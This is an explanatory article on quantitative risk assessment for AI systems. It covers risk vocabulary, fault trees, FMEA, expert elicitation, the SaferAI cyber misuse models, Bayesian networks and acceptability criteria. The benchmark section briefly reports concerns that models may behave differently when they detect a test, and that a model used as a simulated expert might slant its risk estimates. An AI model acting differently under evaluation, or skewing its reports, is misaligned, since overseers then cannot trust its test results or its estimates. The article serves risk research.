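# How quantitative risk assessment informs the design, testing and documentation of AI systems

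## What is quantitative risk assessment, and where does it enter the building of an AI system?

Quantitative risk assessment is a set of methods for estimating, in numbers, how likely a technology is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Engineers developed it for aircraft, missiles and nuclear reactors. By 1971, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, NASA and the aircraft manufacturers had tools for calculating the probability of complicated chains of equipment failure. A government team then applied these tools to reactor accidents, and Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, calls the team's 1975 report the first full-scope use of the approach. Regulators and researchers have since adopted it for AI systems, from single-purpose software, such as programs that read medical scans, to general-purpose models, such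 as those behind chatbots.

A developer can use the estimate to choose between two designs, work out how many test cases are enough, set the error rate that triggers an alarm after release, or justify the release to a regulator. All of these uses depend on agreement about what the estimate measures.

### Risk, hazard and harm

Many international safety standards take their vocabulary from *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft such standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.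 Some risk always remains after protective measures are in place, and this is called residual risk. Safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO and IEC recommend the phrase "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because people may take the word "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean to illustrate the difference between a hazard and a risk. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk. The risk is small on a large liner because the liner is a safeguard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk further but never to zero.

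The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51. The definition is in point 2 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, and the July 2026 amendments, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave it unchanged. However, the Act uses a broader idea of harm, which includes harm to fundamental rights such as privacy as well as to health and safety. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the wording leaves "probability", "severity" and "combination" open to interpretation. Severity is especially hard to measure for rights, because money is a workable unit for property damage but fits poorly with freedom of expression. They suggest ranking harms to rights by how seriously they interfere with the right, without giving them a monetary value.

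### Three questions and a worked example

Kaplan and Garrick break a risk analysis into three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole list of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs 20,000 chest scans a year through software that flags collapsed lungs. Collapsed lungs appear in 2% of the scans, the software misses 5% of those, and 10% of the misses cause serious harm.

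| Step | Rate | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chest scans | | 20,000 |
| Scans that show a collapsed lung | 2% of scans | 400 |
| Collapsed lungs that the software misses | 5% of collapsed lungs | 20 |
| Misses that cause serious harm | 10% of misses | 2 |

The hazard is the missed diagnosis, the harm is the injury to the patient, and the risk from this scenario is two serious harms a year. A risk model is a chain like this one, with a number and its uncertainty for each step from hazard to harm.

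The 5% miss rate is a risk indicator, something measurable that helps to estimate a risk but is not itself one. In a clinic that scans only 1,000 similar patients a year, the same software with the same miss rate would lead to about one serious harm in ten years.

The 10% is the chance of serious harm given that the software has missed the collapse, and the collapses that software misses are probably not typical. A figure for collapsed lungs in general would be too high if most of the missed ones are small and faint, or too low if most occur in very ill patients whose scans are hard to read.

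The table also covers only one scenario. A fuller list would include false alarms, which can lead a doctor to treat a healthy lung. Kaplan and Garrick add a last line, "other", for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They accept the critics' point that every list is incomplete, but argue that people can still discuss what probability to give "other" based on the evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet.

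Two serious harms a year is an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its size. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives this as a common definition of risk, but Kaplan and Garrick find it misleading. Suppose a faulty update had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of disabling the software across a large chain of hospitals, and that 2,000 patients would then come to serious harm. The expected value is again two a year, yet few managers would treat the two cases alike. Kaplan and Garrick therefore prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise considers the expected value insufficient for a decision maker who gives extra weight to extreme losses. The average loses little information when harm comes to one patient at a time, as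 with the missed lungs, but for a rare disaster it doesn't show how many people could be harmed at once.

### Words, bands and numbers

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes three kinds of risk assessment. A qualitative assessment uses categories such as "low" and "high". A semi-quantitative assessment uses bands or scores whose meaning does not carry over to other contexts. A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions in every context, so 4% is always twice 2%.

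The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places each national risk on a grid of five likelihood bands by five levels of impact. It rates the likelihood of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as "High", which means 5–25% within five years. The grid allows floods to be compared with power cuts, which is useful where nobody could defend a precise figure. But it puts 6% and 24% in the same band, and 24% and 26% in different ones. Comparing the labels across scales is even less reliable. On the University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale*, "High" starts at 75% and anything up to 25% is "Negligible", so an event with a probability of 20% is high on the UK scale and negligible on this one.

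Analysts can also do arithmetic with figures, which they can't do with a "low" rate of collapsed lungs and a "moderate" miss rate. By multiplying 2%, 5% and 10%, they can work out that halving the miss rate would cut serious harms from two a year to one, or that a hospital with twice as many scans should expect four. Paté-Cornell argues that adjectives give no rational basis for comparing risks, which matters when money for safety is limited, and that they generally leave out dependencies, such as a single event that makes several safeguards fail together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that analysts can attach a confidence level to a number and check it against later data.

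Quantitative estimates can still be wrong. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones, and that an estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions.

The likelihood rating also depends on which event is assessed. In the chest-scan example, the probability that any one scan leads to serious harm is 2 in 20,000, or 0.01%, which falls in the lowest of the UK's likelihood bands (below 0.2%). The probability that at least one patient comes to serious harm during the year is about 86%, if the cases are independent, which falls in the highest band (above 25%). Gasiola and colleagues worry that this kind of ambiguity encourages "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever interpretation gets its product lighter treatment. Stating the unit in full, here serious harms per year at one hospital, leaves much less room for this.

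Many assessments of AI have stopped well short of such figures. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) found that proposals for managing AI risk mostly required developers to follow and document a process. They wanted assessors to also test the finished model for accuracy, fairness and privacy. The results of such tests are only indicators of risk until someone connects them to a harm. More recently, the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined the AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure that federal agencies had to submit by January 2024. It found that no agency had measured both the size of a harm and its probability.

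### The loop from estimate to review

A developer who estimates the risk once, just before release, can do little with the answer except release the product or hold it back. Guide 51 therefore describes a cycle in which the developer identifies the users, the uses and the hazards, estimates the risk, and keeps reducing it until it is tolerable. For an AI system the loop continues after release:

1. The developer estimates the risk, from test results, past records or the judgement of experts.
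2. The developer compares the estimate with an acceptability criterion, a rule fixed beforehand that says how much residual risk is tolerable. If the rule were one serious harm a year, the chest-scan software would fail it.
3. The developer changes the design. The software could flag scans on weaker evidence, for instance, which would catch more collapsed lungs at the price of more false alarms.
4. Testers run the new version on enough scans to show whether the miss rate has really fallen.
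5. After release, the hospital and the developer monitor the misses, since a new scanner or a different mix of patients can push the rate up again.
6. The developer documents the figures, their origin and the decisions that followed from them.
7. The developer, and in some cases a regulator or an outside assessor, reviews the record. If the estimate no longer holds, the loop starts again.

The AI Act requires a loop of this kind for high-risk AI systems, the categories subject to its safety, testing and documentation duties. The 2026 amendments postponed those duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, risk management is a "continuous iterative process" over the whole life of the system, and the residual risk has to be acceptable. Developers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The word "prior" matters because a developer who chooses the threshold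 after seeing the results can always pass. The article gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating one in the Commission's impact assessment or its later guidelines.

### One purpose or many

The chest-scan software is comparatively easy to assess because it has an intended purpose, which the AI Act defines as the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. (The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) The developer knows who will use the software and on which patients, and can count collapsed lungs in hospital records. A general-purpose model, by the Act's definition, can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It may summarise a patient's notes for one user and draft a fraudulent email for another, so its developer has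 no equivalent of the 20,000 scans and no single kind of error to count.

All three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions become harder. The list of scenarios has no natural end, so more of the risk falls under "other". Some of the gravest consequences, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make, have no past record from which to estimate a rate. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, like the 5% miss rate, from a probability, which is a degree of belief that people can hold even about an event that has never happened. They see no reason to avoid such probabilities, since with too little data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". That is a fair reason to make the estimate, but a weaker reason to trust it as one would trust the miss rate.

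Deliberate misuse adds a problem that the hospital does not have, because attackers learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into handing over passwords. If the first 100 attempts fail, the criminals use what they learned to shape the 101st. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent repeats will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

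Developers can measure a model's capabilities fairly directly, and Touzet and colleagues find that most public estimates go little further. They argue that a capability is a source of risk, and that a capability score belongs among the inputs to a risk model. A score alone is as incomplete as the 5% miss rate without the number of scans or the patients' outcomes. They propose writing out the steps from the capability to the harm and estimating each one with its uncertainty. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) also criticise selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks deserve attention. In their framework, which borrows from nuclear and aerospace practice, assessors estimate bands of likelihood and severity. When evidence is this thin, a band often reflects it better than a single number, provided that the assessor states the band's limits in numbers.

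A company can build a single-purpose product, such as chest-scan software, on top of a general-purpose model. The software still has a known group of patients and a miss rate that testers can measure, so the hospital can calculate its risk as before. The model's other uses need a separate assessment.

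## How are the risk numbers produced?

When a harm is common, analysts can count it. For example, a hospital with enough records can count how many patients were seriously harmed after a missed diagnosis. Many other harms are too rare for that or have never happened, so analysts break them into smaller events, measure or judge the probability of each, and combine the results. The methods differ in how they break the harm down and where the probabilities come from.

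### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a failure and works forwards through what might happen next. The US reactor study of 1975 used both, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

The chest-scan software from the earlier example, with its invented figures, misses 5% of collapsed lungs. Suppose a miss can happen in two ways. The scan may be too blurred to show the collapse, or the software may overlook a collapse that is visible on a clear scan. The software also has a quality check that should reject blurred scans, so a blurred scan leads to a miss only if the check fails too. When several causes must occur together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. When any one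 cause is enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate and calculates one minus the probability that none of them occurs.

- AND gate: 2% of the scans are blurred, and the check lets half of those through, so 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%.
- OR gate: the software overlooks another 4% of collapses, so 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.04) = 4.96%, or about 5%.

The tree helps the developer decide what to fix. A perfect quality check would only lower the miss rate from about 5% to 4%. Halving the misses that even a perfect check wouldn't prevent would lower it from about 5% to 3%.

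Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate is correct only if the 50% is the check's failure rate on blurred scans from this hospital. If the blur came from one old scanner unlike any the developer had tested, the check might pass every blurred image, and the overall miss rate would rise to about 6%. Hidden links like this between failures are a common reason why fault trees give figures that are too low.

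An event tree can start where the fault tree ends. The software misses 20 collapsed lungs a year. Suppose a radiologist later reads every scan and notices the collapse in time in 80% of these cases. Half of the remaining patients come to serious harm before anyone finds the cause.

| What follows the miss | Calculation | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist notices in time | 20 × 0.8 | 16 |
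| The radiologist does not notice in time, and the patient escapes serious harm | 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 2 |
| The radiologist does not notice in time, and the patient comes to serious harm | 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 2 |

The last row gives the same two serious harms a year as before. Two figures, 20% and 50%, have replaced the single 10% in the earlier calculation, and the hospital can look for evidence on each. It can also see that the estimate depends heavily on the radiologist. If doctors came to trust the software and read unflagged scans less carefully, the harm would go up even if the software stayed the same.

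### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes one component or function at a time and asks how it could fail and what would follow. In the common version, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number" and deals with the highest numbers first. Scores for the chest-scan software might look like this:

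| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed collapsed lung | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| False alarm | 5 | 8 | 4 | 160 |

The false alarm ranks first. But these scores are ordinal, so only their order carries information. The team could give the missed collapse a severity of 9 instead of 8 without changing which injury is worse. The missed collapse would then have a product of 162 and rank first, although nothing about the patients or the software had changed.

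The product also doesn't show how far apart two risks are. If each extra point for occurrence means a tenfold rise in frequency, a failure whose occurrence score rises from 3 to 6 becomes a thousand times as common, but its priority number only doubles. Multiplying the inputs is meaningful only if they are actual quantities, such as misses per year.

FMEA is still a good way to collect hazards, because it makes a team go through the whole system. It is weaker at finding combinations of failures, because the team considers failures one at a time and may never consider the blurred scan and the faulty check together. A team can list hazards with FMEA, then build trees for the serious ones and replace the scores with estimated frequencies.

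### From faulty software to deliberate misuse

All of these methods need a list of the ways a system can fail, which is hard to draw up for a general-purpose model. Jackson and colleagues add that large language models can fail in ways that hide the error. The risk of misuse also depends on human choices. For example, the number of cyberattacks in a year depends on how many people want to attack, how often they try and what they hope to gain.

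In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI adapt older risk assessment methods to AI. They developed a six-step procedure and tried it on cyberattacks.

The analysts first choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their initial categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they drop unrealistic ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those that have been common in the past. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the selection towards familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the total over the next 12 months.

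In the second step, the analysts break each scenario into four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They then break down the chance of success by attack stage, using the same gates as in a fault tree. They add a CHOICE gate for cases in which an attacker can try only one of several routes. If two independent routes succeed 30% and 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both has a 58% chance of success, while one who can try only one has at most a 40% chance.

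Dividing an attack into finer stages makes each stage easier to estimate and shows where the attack is most likely to fail. But an expert may picture one kind of attack when estimating an early stage and a different kind when estimating a later one, and the product of the estimates then describes no attack that anyone would carry out. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing when an expert can give a sensible estimate for a stage, or when good data exist for the stage as a whole.

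The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This baseline comes from incident reports, past cases and surveys, and an expert in the field reviews it. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasoning behind those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and the planted errors were large.

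An example with invented figures shows how the factors combine. Without AI, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt must get through three stages, with chances of 20%, 25% and 20%, so 1% of attempts succeed. With AI, the chances at the first two stages rise to 30% each, so 1.8% succeed.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
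| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1.0 |
| Expected damage per year | $5 million | $16.2 million | 3.24 |

The expected damage has more than tripled, even though no single factor has doubled. A developer who measured the model's help with only one stage of the attack would see a modest improvement and could easily underestimate the overall increase in expected damage.

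### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

The figures in the "With AI" column have to be estimated, because nobody has counted attacks by criminals who use a model that is not yet on the market. In the fourth step, the analysts choose risk indicators to stand in for the missing data. These are mostly benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Murray and colleagues think that tests in which experts attack the model and trials that compare people working with and without AI are more thorough, but they prefer benchmarks because these are cheap to run and the same tasks can be given to every new model.

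A usable benchmark has to be relevant to the attack, respected by other researchers and hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks. The analysts rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five that range from easy to hard.

In the fifth step, experts connect those tasks to the factors. An expert supposes that a certain task is the hardest one a model can solve, where solving means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to that model would get through a given stage of an attack. The analysts draw a curve through the estimates for five tasks. When a new model comes out, they can run the benchmark and read the estimates off the curve without going back to the experts.

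The experts follow a protocol called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. They first study the question and answer it alone, so that each forms a view before hearing from the others. Then they see one another's answers and discuss the differences with a facilitator. The discussion lets them share evidence and check whether they understand the question the same way, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second, private estimate, and the analysts combine these final answers.

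An expert gives four answers for each number: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might give a low of 10%, a high of 40% and a best guess of 20%, with 80% confidence. Experts choose their own confidence level because people who are asked for a range at a set level, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow.

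This takes a lot of work. For one scenario with ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert must give 50 such sets of answers twice. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work by people who know both AI and the risk in question. They save some effort by skipping any stage where attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI can add little there.

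The analysts also tried replacing the experts with a language model. The model answers in the role of an invented specialist, such as someone who tests company defences by simulating attacks. It has to analyse the benchmark task, propose a range, check its answer for overconfidence and compare the result with real conditions. The analysts do this with five different specialists and average the answers. In earlier tests, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. When the analysts used two benchmarks that measure similar skills, the estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, which shows that they are consistent but not that they are accurate.

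### Combining the estimates

The sixth step combines the factors. Multiplying all the best guesses would be simple, but it would usually give the wrong average, because uncertainty about damage tends to be lopsided. Suppose that an expert thinks a successful attack most likely costs $500,000, but could cost as little as $100,000 or as much as $3.9 million. Murray and colleagues fit a curve called a PERT distribution to such answers. Its average is

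(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6 = (0.1 + 4 × 0.5 + 3.9) / 6 = $1 million

The average is twice the best guess. Using it in the small case above would raise the expected damage without AI from $5 million to $10 million a year.

The analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to combine several uncertain factors. A computer draws one value for each factor from the experts' distributions, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times. From the results, the analysts can calculate the average and the spread, including, for instance, the amount that 90% of the results fall below.

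In each run, the computer takes all its values from the same expert. This affects the result when some experts give consistently higher estimates than others. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, or 10 successful attacks, and another expects 4,000 attempts with a 4% success rate, or 160 successful attacks. These two results average 85. Averaging each factor separately would give 2,500 attempts with a 2.5% success rate, or only 62.5 successful attacks.

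The spread of the results reflects how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage. It does not include variation between years, so a result at the top of the range does not estimate the damage in the worst year in twenty. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total harm when rare, enormous losses make up much of it, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

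The method also treats some factors as independent when they probably are not. If attacks succeed more often, crime becomes more profitable and more people will try it, but the calculation does not link the success rate to the number of attackers. Adding every such link is impractical because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, five factors have ten possible pairwise links and ten factors have 45.

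### What nine cyber risk models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. The attackers range from an amateur who sends small firms fraudulent emails, to criminal groups that demand ransoms, to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Each risk model estimates expected annual economic damage under three conditions: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI that reliably solves every task in the benchmarks.

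The team chose two benchmarks from about two dozen. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI system must find, exploit or repair. At the time, the best models solved a little over half the tasks in Cybench and about an eighth of those in BountyBench.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine made estimates for one scenario, in which criminals hold small and medium-sized companies to ransom. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented specialists, made estimates for the same scenario as a comparison, and for the eight other scenarios. One human expert then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values. Most of the study's results therefore depend on a language model's estimates.

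In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was in email fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts' reasoning was that AI already helped with writing personalised messages and gathering information about victims. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The scenarios showed no consistent pattern by skill, so they do not support the idea that AI mainly helps beginners or mainly helps experts.

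The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from the model, answering as the experts, often replacing wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones. As the PERT example shows, cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

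The researchers used Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its causes, to measure how much each of the four factors contributed to the changes. In a model that only multiplies, this means comparing the logarithms of the ratios. In the invented case above, the higher chance of success accounts for half of the increase, the extra attempts for about a third and the extra groups for the rest. In the real study, no factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, because the simulated experts expected limited infrastructure and the fear of arrest to hold attackers back. Among the steps that determine the chance of success, AI made the most difference to gaining entry, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

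Two pairs of scenarios compared small targets with large ones to test whether AI would let attackers move to larger victims. The models showed no clear sign of this for ransom attacks, where the number of attackers grew for small firms but hardly at all for large ones. For attacks on infrastructure, AI drew relatively more attackers to large facilities, but the number of successful attacks grew less there than at small ones.

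The scenario that both groups estimated is the best check on the simulated experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, and the human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the human experts are nearer the truth, the other eight scenarios probably understate the effect of AI. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, which is inconsistent when being able to solve that task implies being able to solve all the easier ones.

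The human answers had problems too. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as people would if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with an average of 0.38.

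The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not adapt, both of which raise the risk totals. They also cover only nine kinds of attack, so the totals leave out other cyber risk. The totals are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on overall cyber risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and see more value in comparisons, such as identifying the stage of an attack that AI affects most.

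### Bayesian networks and wide bands

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose including more of the surrounding system in the calculation, including the defences. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables influence which others. Each node has a few possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

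A network of two nodes, again with invented figures, shows how this works. The first node is whether AI can write fraudulent messages as well as an expert, and analysts put the chance at 30%. The second is whether successful email fraud doubles within a year. They put that chance at 60% if AI has the skill and 10% if it does not. The overall chance that fraud doubles is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%.

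Now a model passes a test of persuasive writing. Suppose that a model with the skill would pass 90% of the time and one without it 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that AI has the skill:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

After the test, the chance that fraud doubles rises from 25% to about 43%, because AI is now more likely to have the skill. Analysts can also use the network to reason from fraud back to skill. If there had been no test and they had seen fraud double, the probability that AI had the skill would have risen from 30% to 72%.

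The main attraction of this method is that it can take in new evidence of different kinds. Jackson and colleagues apply it to phishing, using variables such as how realistic the messages are, how victims are chosen, how automated the attacks are and how many there are. Test results could inform some of these variables, and crime statistics could inform others. In one experiment they cite, people clicked on the links in 54% of automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

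They prefer networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say usually needs established historical data. But SaferAI runs its simulations on expert judgement and also arranges its factors as a simple Bayesian network, so the second contrast is weaker than it looks. The two approaches differ mainly in how many connections the analysts include. More connections make the diagram more realistic but require more numbers. A node with five yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one with ten needs them for 1,024. An ordinary network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other over time.

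Wisakanto and colleagues ask for less precision. Their assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. This covers more than choosing a handful of scenarios would, although Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands for likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude, and a matrix combines these into one of ten risk levels. They calculate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it.

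Bands widen quickly when they are multiplied together. If the first probability lies between 10% and 100%, and the other two each lie between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. That may be enough to separate a serious risk from a negligible one, or to decide what to study next, but it would be of little use for checking whether a new safeguard had halved the risk.

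### An estimate for computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, studied a single danger in depth. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, and they looked at worms that destroy or lock data. They estimate that two earlier worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively in 2017.

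They found that by far the hardest part of making such a worm is getting what they call an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that gives extensive control and spreads without any action by the user. The makers of both worms used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. If AI could supply such exploits, it would remove the main obstacle.

Halstead and Righetti compared two scenarios. In one, AI improves no further. In the other, a study finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

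They estimated the difference in two ways. First, they used a risk model that multiplied together the attackers' ability, their willingness and the likely damage. It put the added damage from the first major worm at roughly $1–10 billion a year. Second, they asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters directly about the overall risk. In the AI scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm that causes at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median estimate of total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

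The two approaches roughly agree, which gives some reassurance about the order of magnitude, but they aren't independent because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report before they answered. Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round, and they disagreed widely about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The two approaches may agree on the total partly because these disagreements cancel out.

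Respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, when AI was good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. The median expert expected AI to reach the 25% mark in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Anthropic's Claude Mythos then brought a dramatic improvement in 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model that capable would meet the mark if anyone could download it without safeguards. The damage estimates are less affected because they already assume that AI has the ability, though they may apply sooner than expected.

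### Are benchmark scores good enough evidence?

SaferAI's figures all start from benchmark scores, but benchmark tasks are very different from causing real damage. A hacking puzzle, for example, has a known solution and no defender who fights back. In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, experts considered benchmark results insufficient for risk modelling and most useful as a sign that a capability exists. They worried that developers could tune models to a test, that models might behave differently when they detect one, and that the tests soon become too easy. Once models solve every task, they all get the top score, so the curve that converts scores to risk can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The critics include Murray and Wisakanto, who co-wrote the paper and build these risk models themselves.

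Email fraud is an especially awkward case in the cyber study. It showed the largest increase with the AI of October 2025, but it depends on manipulating people, which neither of the study's benchmarks tests. The simulated experts therefore had to guess how well a model would deceive people from how well it solved hacking puzzles.

Murray and colleagues accept that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in risk. They therefore ask experts to estimate the change, as the nuclear industry does when it lacks data, by considering everything that a model with such a score could probably do. They agree that trials with real people would be better evidence, but such trials are expensive and some are impossible. For example, nobody can recruit a state's best hackers to attack a weapons manufacturer with and without AI. Trials can also test only the AI that exists today, whereas experts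 can say what they would expect from a model that solves harder tasks.

This is a good argument for asking experts, but it gives less reason to think their answers are accurate. Jackson and colleagues describe expert judgement as partly a way to compensate for poor tests, which can shift the uncertainty onto the experts without reducing it. The problem is worse when the expert is a language model, because the same technology then produces both the risk and the estimate of it. A more capable model might even slant its answers.

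The defence also works better for comparing safeguards than for estimating total damage. Two risk models can give different totals but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce damage most, which helps a developer decide where to start. But a claim that an AI model adds less than $1 billion of damage a year depends on the total being right. Murray and colleagues hope to test their method by publishing predictions before a trial and comparing them with the outcome. Until there are such comparisons, the strongest parts of these estimates are the baselines from past attacks, and the weakest is the step from a benchmark score to what criminals will do with the AI model.

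## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

The chest-scan software has an estimated rate of two serious harms a year, so it fails an acceptability criterion of no more than one. With the same estimate, it could pass other common kinds of criterion.

### Four kinds of criterion

An absolute limit is a rate of failure or harm that a system must not exceed. In aviation, a catastrophic failure, such as the loss of flight control, may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a time when faults in aircraft systems were causing roughly four accidents in every 10 million flight hours. Engineers aimed to reduce that to less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target among them, which gives one in a billion flight hours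 for each. The limit therefore rests on the accident record of its time and on a decision about how much safer flying should become.

An absolute limit also needs a suitable unit. With a limit of one serious harm a year per hospital, the software fails at the hospital with 20,000 scans but passes at a clinic with 1,000, although each patient runs the same risk. Aviation avoids this problem by counting failures per flight hour, and the chest-scan developer could likewise count harms per 20,000 scans. A limit per hospital also allows total harm to grow with the number of hospitals. If 500 hospitals each just met the limit, the developer would expect 500 serious harms a year.

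A second approach is to require that a new system be no worse than what it replaces. French railway engineers call this *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Because the comparison is overall, one hazard may grow if others shrink by more. This criterion suits software that takes over work from people whose error rate is known. It is less useful when nothing comparable exists, and it can preserve a level of harm that people put up with only because they had no alternative.

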